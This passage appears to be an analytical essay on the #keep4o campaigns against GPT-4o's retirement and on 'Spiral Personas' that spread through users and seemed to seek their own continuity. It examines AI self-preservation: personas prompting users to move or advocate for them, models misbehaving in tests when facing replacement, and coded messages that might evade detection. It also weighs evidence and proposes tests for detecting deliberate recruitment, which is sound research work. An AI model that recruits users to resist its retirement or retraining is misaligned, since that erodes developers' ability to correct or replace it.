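Her numbers support this only weakly. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any form, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they used the language of grief or betrayal. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used the language of rights, but that is only 16 posts.

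Only 72 posts explicitly described losing a choice, and 22 of those mentioned rights. About 210 other posts mentioned rights without describing such a loss, so more than nine in ten of the posts about rights didn't include the supposed cause. Lai's word lists missed many ways of expressing the loss, so the true share is lower, but it's unclear by how much.

The two measures also overlap in meaning. Lai's criteria for counting a post as being about rights included the language of choice or consent, which someone angry about losing a choice would naturally use. Everyone in the sample had already adopted the campaign's hashtag, so the data can't show what made them join when others didn't. Lai describes the result as an association, but the campaign's press release presented it as proof that users whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance.

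Still, the explanation is plausible. People often push back against a restriction that someone openly imposes on them, and Altman apologized for how sudden the removal was. That same month, about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco. Anthropic had announced the retirement in May and ended access two months later. The mourners gave eulogies and staged a mock resurrection, but Platformer doesn't report that anyone demanded Anthropic reverse its decision. The longer notice may have helped, or Claude 3 may have had fewer devoted users.

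### Contact with other users, and public action

An upset user acting alone can cancel a subscription, but the hashtag and the forums let people find others who felt the same way and act together. Users of GPT-4o collected more than 1,070 testimonials, mailed handwritten letters, recorded tearful videos and announced a mass cancellation for February 13. About 40% of the posts Lai studied were replies, and the largest share of these, 39%, went to Altman, who could reverse the decision.

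Users could also leave, but few of the August posts mentioned it. When Soulmate, a companion app, closed in 2023, some of its users rebuilt their companions on other services. Lai suggests that GPT-4o's users saw their companion as inseparable from the model and so could only protest. But by February, some had begun building substitutes on their own computers, using the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI still sold to developers and training the substitutes with the original.

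Spores serve the same purpose for a persona. If users can move a companion to another model, fewer of them have a reason to campaign to keep the old one, so the developer faces less pressure.

The #keep4o campaign continued after the model's retirement. According to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, the movement made a written submission to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The post cites that submission to argue against Google's treatment of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the grievance has already spread to users of another company's model.

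### Did GPT-4o ask for any of this?

No published evidence shows that GPT-4o started either campaign. Lai and Wu both studied public posts, which don't show what GPT-4o had told the people who wrote them. Some observers claim that GPT-4o sometimes drafted emails to OpenAI's researchers, but it would have done that for any user who asked.

The timing makes it unlikely that GPT-4o deliberately organised the August protests. OpenAI announced the removal as it happened, so the model had no warning it could have acted on. Thousands of people were protesting within hours, when most of them could no longer reach GPT-4o in ChatGPT. At most, the model could have prepared people earlier by encouraging attachment or telling them that AI systems deserve protection.

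In 2026 GPT-4o had a better opportunity to argue against its replacement, because users could still talk to it for 15 days after the announcement. But the campaign says that OpenAI changed the model's instructions during this period so that it would describe the move to a newer model as safe and beneficial. If that is accurate, GPT-4o was instructed to argue for its replacement at the only time it could have argued against it, and many users ignored its advice.

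The way a model responds to users could have made these campaigns larger even if the model never mentioned its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users so much that they oppose its retirement. A model that tends to agree with its users would also encourage someone who was thinking of joining a protest.

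UFAIR is closer to an example of a persona prompting people to advocate for it, but a newspaper's account isn't enough to establish whether the persona or its user first suggested a rights group. OpenAI could investigate GPT-4o by finding conversations from those 15 days that mention the petition and checking whether the model or the user brought it up. If the model often raised it with users who had shown no interest in its retirement, that would be the first good evidence of recruitment.

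### How pressure reaches a decision

Subscribers have the most direct influence. "No 4o, no money," one user wrote. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, so OpenAI would lose $24 million a year if 100,000 people cancelled and $168 million if 700,000 did. Ignoring the few users on more expensive plans, these figures are upper limits, because many people who threaten to cancel stay. OpenAI would also save whatever it spent on running the old model and keeping it safe. It said that retiring models let it concentrate on those that most people use.

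GPT-4o's advocates seem to have had few allies inside OpenAI, where employees can influence decisions. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o an "insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon. Another employee advertised a mock funeral for it on the day of its retirement. Dassanayake and colleagues feared that an AI system would win over its developer's own staff, but GPT-4o's personality seems to have put off at least some of OpenAI's.

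Courts and regulators mostly consider what a company has promised and what harm it has done. The campaign asked the US Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers. It cited Altman's pledge to give notice and his October 2025 statement that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. One user said in *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't* that the company had promised in writing in June 2025 to keep the model available after GPT-5.

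Such a complaint could succeed without anyone deciding whether an AI system has interests. But the likely remedy would be a refund or a longer notice period, and perhaps a fine, rather than an order to run a model indefinitely. OpenAI also faced legal pressure to retire GPT-4o, because several families have sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model contributed to suicides. OpenAI didn't cite the lawsuits as a reason for the retirement, but a company facing such claims has an obvious reason to stop offering the model.

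Legislators can do more, because they could require a notice period or grant AI systems legal protection. But fifteen days is far too short to pass a law, so an appeal to legislators can hardly save a particular model, although it could affect how companies retire later ones.

### Why the first campaign worked and the second didn't

The two campaigns had much the same aim and relied on many of the same arguments, but the circumstances had changed in OpenAI's favour.

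| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Position of GPT-4o | Default model until that day | Chosen by 0.1% of users a day |
| Other models withdrawn | Nearly all the older ones | Several with little use |
| Replacement | GPT-5, new that day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
| Result | Return for paying users | Retirement as planned |

In August, people who loved GPT-4o protested alongside people who had lost o3 or a workflow they had carefully built. GPT-5 had just come out, and many users found it disappointing. OpenAI could easily restore a model it had been running a few days earlier, and doing so gave it time to improve GPT-5. By February, most users had moved on, and only the committed ones still protested.

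OpenAI had also spent the intervening months addressing users' objections. It said that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed time to adapt their work and preferred the model's warmth, and that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The campaigners lost GPT-4o but, in OpenAI's view, helped to preserve some of what they liked about it, though many of them found the newer models cold.

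Users' attachment to GPT-4o had become an argument for retiring it. OpenAI listed less "emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5, and Altman said in February that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more". As people's pleas for GPT-4o grew more desperate, they seemed to add to the evidence that it was bad for them. Another AI system that won devoted advocates could face the same problem, since its developer may see their devotion as a sign that the system is harming them.

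Two campaigns are too few to show which of these differences decided the outcome. OpenAI might have refused in February even if ten times as many people had still been using the model. But the cases suggest that advocates have the most influence just after a sudden change, when many ordinary users are also annoyed and the old model is still easy to restore. If so, the August campaign delayed the model's retirement, and keeping a system available for years would require people to continue campaigning long after the initial change.

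### When a developer changes a model instead of retiring it

When a developer retires a model, everyone can see which model is gone and when. If the developer instead retrains the model and keeps its name, users may notice only that the replies feel different. They can't easily prove that the model has changed, because an unchanged model also gives different answers to the same question.

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some GPT-4o conversations to another model, without retraining or retiring GPT-4o. Users noticed within days and were furious. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional. A petition against the switching, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, shows 513 signatures, compared with about 22,000 for the petition against losing the model.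 The two petitions had different organisers and ran for different periods, so the gap is only weak evidence that fewer users objected to the switching than to losing the model.

Retraining is also harder to reverse. To undo it, the company must still have the earlier weights and be willing to offer them. OpenAI sold developers access to the later versions of GPT-4o under a single name that always pointed to the newest one, and withdrew that name on February 17, 2026. Wu notes that OpenAI has never offered a fixed copy of these versions. The version still available predates the 2025 updates, so it isn't the GPT-4o that many campaigners knew.

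A large enough change to an AI system can provoke a campaign even if the system keeps its name. In 2023, the companion app Replika scaled back its characters' romantic behaviour, which left many users distraught. It later restored the feature for existing customers. *Let Us Keep Our AI Companions*, a petition to OpenAI, lists resets, policy changes and quiet memory updates as threats. But if a developer makes a change gradually, users may never feel that they have lost something. An AI system trying to avoid retraining would therefore have more trouble finding advocates than one trying to avoid retirement, and its users might defend the retrained version without knowing that anything had changed.

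### Retirement policies that lower the stakes

Developers can reduce the pressure before a campaign begins, most simply by giving more notice. In May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice before retiring o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. It had given no notice for GPT-4o's first withdrawal and 15 days for the second. OpenAI hasn't said whether the protests led to the longer notice. More notice helps people who need to adapt their work, but it also gives advocates, and any AI system that tries to recruit them, more time to organise.

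In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about later models, but it did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising the same for every model. *Save GPT-4o* cited Anthropic's commitments as a precedent.

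A promise to keep the weights makes retirement less final for a system that cares about its own survival. In Thornley's model, this raises the value the agent expects if someone presses the shutdown button, so it has less to gain from preventing that. The promise may do less for users, who still lose access. It may comfort someone who thinks of retirement as killing, but it won't help someone whose work depends on the model. Interviewing a model could also strengthen people's belief that it has wishes worth defending.

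Releasing the weights, as the #keep4o movement demanded, would satisfy nearly all of its members. But if the model later proved harmful, the developer couldn't withdraw it, and anyone could run it without safeguards. Lai suggests less drastic measures, such as archives, optional access to old models and ways of carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model.

How a developer decides which models to keep also matters. When Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI would watch GPT-4o's usage, he tied the model's future to how many people kept choosing it. Like OpenAI's user tests before a launch, that rule rewards attachment as well as usefulness. If a developer instead announces each model's retirement date at launch and keeps to it despite protests, devoted users can't keep a model available longer. The drawback is that the developer would also have to ignore users who are right that the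 replacement is worse.

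## Early warning or misleading comparison?

The campaigns for GPT-4o show that users can delay a model's retirement, but they don't show how the Spiral Personas of 2025 relate to an AI system that recruits people on purpose. Someone who cites Lopez's reports as a warning could mean that they show an early stage of such recruitment. A more modest claim is that they show only that a persona can spread through its users and turn some of them into advocates, which is one step in such a process. A sceptic could answer that the personas resemble the threat but had causes that a deliberate campaign wouldn't share.

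### The case for an early stage

The best evidence for an early stage is that the personas seemed to be preserving themselves. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reports that users fairly often moved a persona from ChatGPT to another company's model, and that the AI often seemed to have suggested the move. One case appeared to involve only DeepSeek. If the behaviour were just a quirk of GPT-4o, we wouldn't expect it to continue so easily in other models.

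Personas also wrote repeatedly of an "ache", which Lopez took to mean not existing after a chat ends. The word surprised her because it seemed to come up independently in so many cases. She knew of no human story about AI that used the idea, so the models didn't seem to be repeating a cliché.

Selection could eventually produce planning too. In a later essay, *Optimisation* (2026), Douglas draws a distinction much like the one between planned influence and selected spread. A hacker who breaks into a secure system predicts what will work, while bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through selection alone. A reader replied that when an agent's surroundings vary too much for fixed habits to work, selection may favour one that can predict for itself. If personas that adapt their pleas to each user get copied more often, the 2025 personas could be forerunners of personas that plan.

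Each part of this case has a weakness. "Ache" may just be a word that GPT-4o tended to use, and Lopez herself wanted to find out whether personas had arrived at it separately or picked it up from one another. The argument from selection also requires personas to have become better at adapting from one month to the next, and her account doesn't show this.

Without transcripts, we usually can't tell who first suggested saving or moving a persona. In one chat log described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the user suggested it first, asking for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Anyone who saw only the finished message might have concluded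 that the persona was trying to preserve itself.

### The case for one working link

Showing that one link can work takes much less evidence, because a single well-documented case can be enough, however the researcher found it. Lopez's sample doesn't represent chatbot users in general, but it shows that some people will post a persona's manifestos, store its description and argue for its rights. This remains true whether or not the model had any aim.

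But we also learn little about the threat from this claim, which doesn't cover how often users become advocates or whether a more persuasive model would win more of them. Nor does it establish that the spread of personas fed the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Lopez searched for people who posted a persona's writing, and Lai collected posts with the hashtag #keep4o, so we can't tell how many people belonged to both groups. If few did, the spread of personas may have contributed little to GPT-4o's return.

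### The case for other causes

The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o, a model notorious for flattery. Many of the users were already interested in mysticism and wanted the chatbot to awaken. New cases slowed after OpenAI withdrew the model, and the personas that opposed Spiralism seemed to mirror their users. A reader of *Persona Parasitology* concluded that spores and messages between AIs were "window-dressing" that made the conversations more interesting, and that training had produced the behaviour.

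*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a dataset called "bliss" and had it continue ordinary openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. One of the resulting documents contains praise for the spiral, a seed and a request that readers share it. No user had asked for an awakening, and no reader had chosen this text over others. The result shows that a request to share text can be part of a style a model has learned. It doesn't explain where GPT-4o's personas came from, because the researchers had put the persona into the model themselves.

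The fall in August 2025 is weaker support because OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and new cases kept appearing. Some writers who blame the model's training also describe the events as planned. *The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the trouble to a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, but also describes the model as creating Spiralism "to propagate itself through human hosts". The post cites Lopez for the facts, but Lopez thought it more likely that most of the parasitism had emerged without a plan.

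Training and willing users explain most of what Lopez saw with the fewest assumptions. That explanation is compatible with the claim that one link can work, because a model can win advocates by accident. But it competes with the view that the 2025 behaviour is an early stage, which requires some reason to expect that behaviour to develop into planning. So far the main reason is a general argument about selection.

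### Whether the cases measure persuasion

*What Parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs Persuasion Capabilities*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, treats the reports as a preview of more persuasive AI. It mostly argues that training rewards convincing replies, because people who compare two replies often can't tell which is correct and choose the more convincing one. The post argues that this problem grows as models approach human ability and their mistakes become harder to spot. The writer also held very personal conversations with GPT-5, found them as addictive as social media, and talked for much longer than expected. The post predicts that AI will surpass everyone at persuasion well before it surpasses people at AI research.

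The argument about training is plausible, but the reports of Spiral Personas don't make it more so. The conversations with GPT-5 show that a chatbot can hold someone's attention, but not that it can change their mind. Later experiments found AI more persuasive than expert debaters in short written conversations, which partly supports the post's prediction. However, that evidence came from randomly assigned participants, not from the parasitic cases.

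Measuring persuasion requires knowing what people would have believed or done without the persuader, which is unknown for Lopez's users. Some may have changed their views because of the chatbot. Others may have already held similar views and sought out a persona that shared them, or used the chatbot to put those views into words. All of them would have written much the same posts, so a researcher can't tell from the posts who was persuaded.

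Lopez has some evidence that individual people changed, since many accounts dropped their earlier interests. But she noticed these accounts because they had changed. People also take up new obsessions without chatbots, and a search for the most striking changes would find those people too.

The controlled experiments have the opposite problem of being too small to catch rare cases. Lopez cites a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users. If 19,000 of them had become carriers, a number within the range she guessed, that would be one user in 10,000. At that rate, the study of 76,977 people by Hackenburg and colleagues would include about eight such users, and the later comparison with expert humans, which had 6,923 participants, would probably include none. Even if these few people reacted far more strongly than everyone else, the average effect would hardly change.

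Trials also tend to measure something narrower than what Lopez describes. Wardle (2026) argues that research using language models to counter false beliefs mostly treats persuasion too narrowly, as a short-term change in attitude. A single conversation and a rating scale can't measure what happens to someone who becomes devoted to a persona over four months.

A longer randomized experiment could combine the two kinds of evidence. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that chatbots influence people mainly by changing how they see themselves. A developer could test this by randomly giving some consenting users a chatbot that avoids telling them what kind of person they are, then comparing their attachment and beliefs with other users' after several months. If OpenAI released its March 27 update to a random group of users before everyone else, it may already have data for a similar comparison.

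### How much one observation should count

An observation supports one account over another only if it is more likely on that account. The ratio of the two likelihoods shows by how much:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if influence was planned ÷ chance if spread was selected)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that planned influence caused a group of cases, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader then learns that the personas ask for continuity. If that is 80% likely with planning and 50% likely with selection alone, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. The odds rise to 1.6 to 4, or about 29%. The reader should be slightly more confident that the influence was planned, but selection is still the better explanation.

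With the same figures, a careful search that found no such requests would be stronger evidence. The chance of finding none is 20% with planning and 50% without it, a ratio of 0.4, which would lower the probability of planning from 20% to about 9%. Without such a search, a lack of data would not justify this reduction.

Repeated observations strengthen the evidence only if they are independent. Five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would multiply the odds by about 10.5 and raise the probability from 20% to 72%. A hundred posts from one model may count as little more than one observation, because the same weights produced them all. The many similar pleas in Lopez's record are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

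### Douglas's predictions in late 2026

Douglas used the biology of parasites to make four predictions for people to check in late 2026. So far, there is evidence about two of them.

| Prediction | Score by October 2026 | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct strains for each route of transmission | Leaning against | Samples of private chats, public posts and agents' messages, all collected and coded in the same way |
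| Stable behaviour with changing symbols | Behaviour partly, symbols no | Repeated counts in posts that researchers found without searching for the symbols |
| Evasion of countermeasures | Can't be scored yet | Rates and styles of personas before and after a known change to a filter or model |
| A split between mild and severe cases | Can't be scored yet | Measures of harm in a random sample of long-term users |

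Douglas considered the prediction about strains the easiest to prove wrong. He wrote that if the phenomenon still had the same dynamics, style and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, published in August 2026, describes communities interested in AI sentience whose work converges on recursion, awakening, mirrors and hidden patterns, with the spiral as the central image. That sounds like the same style a year later, but the paper cites Lopez's 2025 post for the spiral, so it may be describing the old cases again.

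Some laboratory evidence supports Douglas. In *Mind Viruses*, texts selected to spread in one kind of network did poorly in another. But the researchers carried out that selection themselves, and the strains Douglas predicted would have to arise without such help.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the obvious place to look for a strain that spreads from AI to AI. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the most common theme in posts there was reflection on consciousness and identity, at 31%, while another 22% of posts were about building and repairing software. But people can tell their agents what to post, so these figures don't show what agents would write on their own.

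Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. The software behind many of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore calculated how irregular each agent's posting was:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores about 0.18, while one with gaps of 0.5, 11, 1 and 3.5 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.05. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this measure, 55% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

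The method is useful but rough. Technical faults could make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and an owner could write posts for an agent that publishes on schedule. Li's main check relied on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours afterward, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This shows that irregular agents had attentive owners, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that the owners influenced the posts. Signs of human involvement in the posts' content didn't match the timing at all. Li takes this to mean that content and timing capture different kinds of influence, but it also means the content didn't support the timing measure.

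Two other studies add to the doubt. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that claims about identity on Moltbook were concentrated among certain accounts. The site's busiest account posted 6,384 times in 15 days. The researchers didn't verify that the accounts belonged to agents, and they considered the lack of a comparison with a human forum their biggest gap. We therefore can't tell whether agents discuss these subjects more than people on a similar site would. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) argues that humans keep agents' posts novel, and that the posts otherwise become more alike. When asked what made its posts different, one agent said it wanted other agents to want to break out of their "digital sandbox". We can't tell from its answer whether its owner had given it that aim.

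There is no good evidence of separate strains, and some evidence that the style has stayed the same. Douglas allowed for this, writing that strains may not have had time to diverge if each round of copying takes days or weeks and few people are involved. He accepted that parasitology would then be little use for predicting what happens next.

Douglas's prediction about symbols has been less accurate than his prediction about behaviour. He expected personas to keep seeking continuity, spreading seeds and arguing for AI rights, while spirals and alchemical symbols gave way to other imagery. The spiral was still appearing in 2026, both in descriptions of the communities and in text that Qwen3-8B wrote. Talk of persistence has lasted as well. But arguing for AI rights proved fragile in *Mind Viruses*, where a text about AI welfare lost its position on rights as agents passed it along, so the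 style of these texts may last longer than their demand for rights.

Douglas had hedged here too. He thought the spiral might be useful to the pattern because it is associated with recursion and growth, and he pointed out that Christianity has kept some of its imagery for thousands of years. A familiar symbol also helps followers find one another. This part of the prediction is hard to test if a symbol can be classified after the fact as either decoration or a useful feature.

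Scoring evasion requires knowing what developers changed and when. The coded messages that Lopez found in 2025 aren't evidence of evasion, because they may not have been a response to any countermeasure. They also didn't work very well. Lopez gave one message made of emojis and symbols to several models and told them only that it was meant for an AI. Most agreed on a vague gist about cycles, awareness and not confining the mind. Kimi K2 interpreted it as advice on protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 denied that it meant anything. A campaign couldn't have passed on a date or a name this way, though newer models might do better.

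Searching for symbols could also mislead researchers. Lopez found that triangular alchemical symbols were a good sign of a Spiral Persona. If personas dropped these symbols to avoid detection, researchers would find fewer of them and might wrongly conclude that suppression had worked.

The way researchers find people can also create the split between mild and severe cases. The study of 19 users' chat logs recruited people who reported harm, many of them from a support group, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Lai's posts came from people well enough to join a public campaign. Comparing these two groups would show a split even if most users fell somewhere in between. Douglas was especially unsure of this prediction, and the mild cases he had in mind are ones that "we never hear about".

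### Signs of planned influence

Appeals for continuity are likely whether or not there is a plan, so they are weak evidence of one. How a system responds to changed circumstances is better evidence. According to Douglas's *Optimisation*, a system that predicts can find a new way to its goal when circumstances change, while behaviour produced by selection usually works poorly in situations unlike those that shaped it.

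| Sign | Data needed | Who holds it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals timed to a retirement notice | Dated chats from before and after the notice, and what the model could have known about it | The developer, and users willing to share their chats | Users bring up the news or are more upset |
| Arguments fitted to people with power over the decision | Chats with those people and with similar users who have no such power | The developer, and the people themselves | The model adapts to every user |
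| The same effort across unconnected users | Chats, and what each user had read or pasted in | The developer, forums and users | The users share a model, a seed or a source |
| Persistence when it costs user approval | Replies after users object, with ratings and stored memories | The developer | The chat history or memory keeps the persona going |

To test for timing, a developer could compare copies of a model that can look up the retirement notice with copies that can't, counting only chats where the user hasn't mentioned the retirement. Suppose, as an invented example, that appeals for help rise from 1 to 4 per 10,000 chats among copies that can look it up, and from 1 to 3 among copies that can't. The users' changed mood would then explain most of the increase, and knowledge of the notice could explain only the remaining 1 in 10,000. Even that might come from a habit of pleading whenever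 retirement comes up in the text, so the developer would also have to check whether the appeals suited the time left.

Outsiders could look for such appeals in chats that users donate. The labelling tool from the study of the 19 users is public and uses a language model to mark 28 kinds of message. In the study's own check, the model agreed with human labellers nearly as often as they agreed with one another. That may be good enough for common behaviours such as flattery, but not for rare ones. If real appeals make up 0.1% of messages and the tool wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there will be about ten false alarms for every real appeal, so people would have to read every flagged message.

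Arguments aimed at powerful people would be harder to notice because there might be very few. A comment under *Persona Parasitology* suggests that the worst cases may involve winning over particular influential people rather than spreading widely. A count of carriers or posts would miss this. Researchers could simulate it with a user who favours retiring the model. They would tell the model in one version that the user is an intern, and in the other that the user is a board member who will vote on the retirement. A model that only mirrors its users would agree with both, while one that plans to avoid retirement might argue harder with the board member. The researchers should repeat the test with a decision that doesn't affect the model, such as an office move, in case it argues more with important people whatever the topic.

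Unconnected users who report the same appeal may only share a model or a source, and a small amount of text can spread a false idea. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* describes how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it. Language models later described the condition as real to people who asked for medical information.

Identical wording points towards a habit or a shared source. Planning would be more likely if the model pursued the same goal in different ways, such as asking a journalist to write an article and a programmer to copy its files. A developer would still have to check that the users hadn't suggested these methods.

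Persistence is the hardest sign to interpret, because it could reflect a goal or a behaviour that has outlasted its usefulness. A model trained to please would normally drop an appeal that annoyed the user, so one that continued would seem to be pursuing another goal. But a persona that repeats the same plea after three objections may only be continuing a behaviour that worked in earlier conditions. Douglas compares this kind of behaviour to people eating so much ice cream that they develop heart problems, because their appetites evolved in different conditions. There would be stronger evidence of a goal if the model dropped the plea and later returned to its aim with an argument better suited to that user, even in a new chat with no stored memories of the persona.

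A system with a plan might also stop asking in order to keep the user's goodwill, so a model that gives way immediately may still have one. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling the model that the conversation is its last chance to affect the decision, so that it would gain nothing by waiting.
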